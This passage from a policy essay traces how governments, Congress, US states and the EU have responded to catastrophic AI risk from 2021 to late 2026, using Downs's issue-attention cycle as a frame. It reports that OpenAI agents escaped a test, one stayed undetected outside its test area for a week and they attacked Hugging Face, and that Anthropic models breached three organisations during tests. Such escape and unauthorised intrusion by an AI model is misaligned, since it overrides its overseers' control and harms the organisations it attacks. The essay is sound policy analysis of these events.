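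Hatz and colleagues found no significant change in how officials expected AI to affect jobs, surveillance or democracy, or in their support for specific policies such as a tax on robots. The swing towards pessimism about 2100 is hard to interpret because that question was also used in a separate experiment within the survey. Each official saw only five of the 15 specific policies, so about 170 people a year answered each policy question, and the survey could have missed a real shift of less than ten points.

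Across both years, just over half the officials said they did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought their local government was unlikely to have to make any in the next few years. ChatGPT may have convinced many of them that somebody should regulate AI without giving them a clearer idea of what the rules should be.

Different people answered each year, so the survey can't show that any individual changed her mind, and other events in those 12 months may have contributed. Township officials also have no power over frontier models. Still, the result suggests that one visible event can quickly change a general attitude without much changing opinions about particular laws.

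### The alarm of 2023 and the retreat in Paris

National governments put AI on the agenda within a year of ChatGPT's release. In May 2023, leading scientists and company heads signed the statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park acknowledging that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The US Senate held nine private forums on AI that autumn, including one titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios".

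Omaar (2023), an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told senators at that forum that talk of "God-like AI" resembled earlier fears that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The comparison is weak because physicists could check the fear about the collider against cosmic rays, which have struck the Earth at higher energies for billions of years, but nobody has a similar check for superintelligence. Despite the comparison, Omaar proposed an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, that would develop tests for AGI, watch for its arrival and prepare a response.

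Binding action was limited and did not last. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, but Trump revoked the order less than 15 months later. The Senate forums led to a May 2024 document recommending at least $32 billion a year in spending on AI research and development, but Congress passed no law on frontier models.

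By February 2025 the danger had fallen down the agenda, although officials remained aware of it and the evidence had not become weaker. Bletchley had hosted an AI Safety Summit, but that month Paris hosted an AI Action Summit. Vice-President Vance dismissed worries about safety there, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the closing declaration. Bengio and his colleagues had published the first full edition of their international assessment less than two weeks earlier, and Peter Kyle gave his warning about losing control of AI in Munich the same week as the summit.

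American politicians also kept talking about the risk. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, collects statements that politicians of both parties made in the summer of 2025. One politician said that the race to be first in AI might be "the race to be the first to lose control". Campaigners chose the statements, so we can't tell from them how common the view was. That July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, which left the states free to act where Congress had not.

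### From a roundtable to a voluntary accord

At the House roundtable of April 2026, members asked about chatbots handling government data, AI-made pornography and military systems that might refuse orders. Representative Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded the think tank that employed Omaar, did not think AI would kill everyone but wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to set sensible limits, according to the Office of Rep. Dave Min. These members were clearly aware of the danger, but they had met for a discussion and had no bill to consider.

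Two of their colleagues, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, were moving away from the doubts about strict rules they had voiced in 2024. In June 2026 Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require incident reports and independent audits. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Lieu is promoting the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to shut their systems down. Lieu had asked what specific harm a law would prevent, so his change looks like a response to evidence.

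The White House also acted in June, ordering a voluntary process for the government to review frontier models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) suggests the models' cybersecurity risks prompted the order.

In July OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Reports suggested that an agent had been outside its test area for a week before OpenAI realised. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who campaigns with ControlAI, told Ahmed (2026) in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that she "could not believe how far down [she] had to scroll" to find the news. At the end of the month, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

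Senior senators began negotiating a safety bill in September. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reports that the Democrat Amy Klobuchar was working on it with the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune. People who knew of the talks said the main motive was Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. It is odd that a resignation moved senators more than an attack that had already happened. Senators may have needed someone to explain the attack's significance, or Coxon may have spoken up when concern had already been growing for weeks. OpenAI and outside investigators had published detailed reports on the attack only in late August.

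The talks lost momentum within days. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. On 15 September, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on a different bill. By 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), it was unclear whether senators would introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. Hawley had also opened a Senate inquiry into the Hugging Face attack and sent OpenAI 16 questions.

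President Trump had meanwhile written that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, as Axios reported. On the day the Senate talks were reported to have stalled, he and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord commits the companies to internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee that reviews the results. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

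The accord now has deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed to have an internal team and an outside auditor in place by the end of the year, and to aim for a board review by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A company that misses a deadline will face no penalty beyond embarrassment.

In September, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it was investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. The commission can compel companies to provide testimony and documents, and the law firm Baker Botts expects it to do so. This is real legal pressure, but consumer law makes it easier for the commission to punish deception than to stop a company from training a dangerous model.

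### After the midterms

The November elections gave Democrats a House majority of at least 259 to 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters in the NBC exit poll called the issue crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called it a major factor. The economy, petrol prices, corruption and democracy still worried voters more.

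Much of this concern was about data centres rather than AI models. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that 41 local measures to restrict data centres were on ballots in ten states, and that voters sided against the industry in all but one. Democrats who took hard-line positions on data centres also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

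The Senate has acted on this kind of complaint. It voted 62 to 33 for a bill that would make data centres using more than 20 megawatts pay more of the cost of expanding the electricity grid, as TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs* reports. The House has yet to act. Unlike a bill on loss of control, this one had obvious beneficiaries and included faster permits that energy companies wanted.

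Public pressure can also produce action that is weaker than it looks. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, announced before the election that the state would stop issuing permits for data centres. Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some, and the state had to shut down its automatic system.

In early December there was still no federal AI safety law and no agreement on what one should contain. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists proposals for safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and shutdown switches. Legislators disagree about whether federal rules should override state ones. Lau and colleagues report that some future committee chairs are lobbying against a new House committee on AI because it would take work from their own committees.

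Congress also shows signs of preparing. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety, which plans to investigate AI failures and advise Congress. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require disclosures and audits when companies use AI to build better AI. Lau and colleagues note that Obernolte, the bill's Republican author, has not accepted her changes, so a stronger bill may lose his support. A Democratic Congress would still need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override his veto.

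### Where binding rules exist

States and the European Union have gone further than Congress. In September 2025 California required large developers of frontier models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In September 2026 it added two more laws. One requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess new frontier models, and sets a date of January 2028 for doing so. The other creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029. LaCasse notes that neither new law requires the shutdown capability in the vetoed SB 1047. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq.

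The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal had no rules for such models, but legislators added them during negotiations. When ChatGPT appeared, the EU already had a suitable bill, whereas Congress had none. The EU has also partly retreated. A July 2026 law postponed the duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review.

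The table scores each episode on the three steps. The scores are judgements, and another reader might move some of them by one level.

| Episode | Awareness | Place on the agenda | Binding action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI companies in 2021 | Low | None | None |
| Extinction statement, Bletchley and Senate forums, 2023 | High | High | Some: a reporting order, later revoked |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | High | Low | None |
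| House roundtable, April 2026 | High | Some | None |
| Intrusions by AI agents, July–August 2026 | High | Some: a bill on shutdown switches | None |
| Senate inquiry, talks and White House accord, September 2026 | High | High | None new: the accord is voluntary |
| US Congress after the midterms | High | High | None so far |
| California and New York | High | High | Some: disclosure and incident reports |
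| European Union | High | High | Some: risk assessment and incident reports |

"High" awareness here describes the officials who took part. It is compatible with the ignorance that García Martínez found among ordinary parliamentarians in 2025.

### Will attention fade again?

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in which public attention to a problem rises and falls in five stages. At first only experts worry. A dramatic event then alarms the public, who are confident that the problem can be solved. Next, people learn how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Interest then declines as they become discouraged or bored, or prefer not to think about the threat. Finally, the problem gets only occasional attention, though agencies and programmes created during the alarm usually survive.

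Downs thought a problem was likely to go through this cycle if it did not directly harm most people, arose from arrangements that benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and was not exciting enough to hold attention.

The years from 2023 to 2025 fit Downs's stages well. ChatGPT caused alarm, governments held a summit, and in 2024 opponents of SB 1047 stressed the costs of strict rules. The Paris summit marked a decline in attention, which the UK AI Security Institute survived. But almost any rise and fall in attention would fit, because Downs did not say how long each stage lasts.

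The autumn of 2026 looks like a second alarm, and the Senate talks may have stalled because senators had begun to weigh the drawbacks of acting. Public concern about losing control of AI may fade, since most people have not suffered from it and millions benefit from AI. However, Downs expected concern about pollution to fade more slowly than concern about other problems, partly because people could see it and could blame a small group of companies for it. People can blame a small group of companies for both data centres and a loss of control of AI, but they can see only the data centres, so voters may stay angry about those for years after they lose interest in the models.

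AI also differs from Downs's examples in that the technology keeps improving. Better models could cause new incidents, each of which might restart the cycle before attention had fallen far. Attention in 2026 would then be part of a rising trend with dips. Only about three months have passed since the September alarm, too few to tell whether this is happening. Counting hearings and repeating the same poll questions through 2027 would help, especially in months with no new incident. If attention in those months stayed well above its early 2026 level, Downs's cycle would describe it poorly.

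The new Congress meets in January 2027. If attention does fade, a bill that takes two years to negotiate might reach a vote after most voters have lost interest. The EU's experience suggests drafting the bill before the next alarm.

### The four premises on the record

The signs have been visible so far. AI agents attacked real organisations, and companies and outside investigators published accounts of the attacks. But these accounts cover only the signs that somebody noticed. Associated Press quotes Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports compulsory audits, as saying it is getting harder to understand why models do what they do. The UK AI Security Institute has also warned that AI may begin improving itself before any signs of this appear. The first premise could therefore hold for years and then fail when it was most needed.

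Policy elites have noticed AGI, though later than they could have from the companies' announcements. Governments that ignored AGI in 2021 signed declarations about AI catastrophe in 2023. The change in Obernolte's and Lieu's views is stronger evidence than any declaration, because it went against what both men had said in public. The record gives more support to Muehlhauser's doubt that elites act on warnings than to doubt that they hear them.

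The third premise, that elites will take safety measures, is true of the EU and some American states but not yet of Congress. Measures to slow AI are harder to adopt than the asteroid search was. NASA has succeeded in finding more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, but the search was cheap and didn't require anyone to give up a profitable business. Slowing AI would cost companies a great deal and might help China, as Miller predicted in the argument about racing. Many people profit from work that might lead to extinction, though Salamon was right that nobody would profit from extinction itself.

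It is harder to judge whether the measures will be enough, because the absence of a catastrophe could be due to good rules or to luck. Most of the binding rules require companies to describe, assess and report risks. These duties would help regulators learn from small failures, and Christiano's optimism depends on such learning. The July intrusions were the kind of failure he had in mind, serious but recoverable. But reporting that a model is dangerous does not stop its release unless somebody has the power and the will to block it.

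In the United States, that decision is still largely up to the companies. The accord's board committees are due to start reviewing audits by the end of January 2027, and Trump's Super Intelligence Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities at about the same time. If an auditor finds a serious fault in a model and the board delays its release, the voluntary system will have produced a delay that no federal law requires. If the board releases the model anyway and Congress learns of the fault, its members will have a specific case on which to base legislation.
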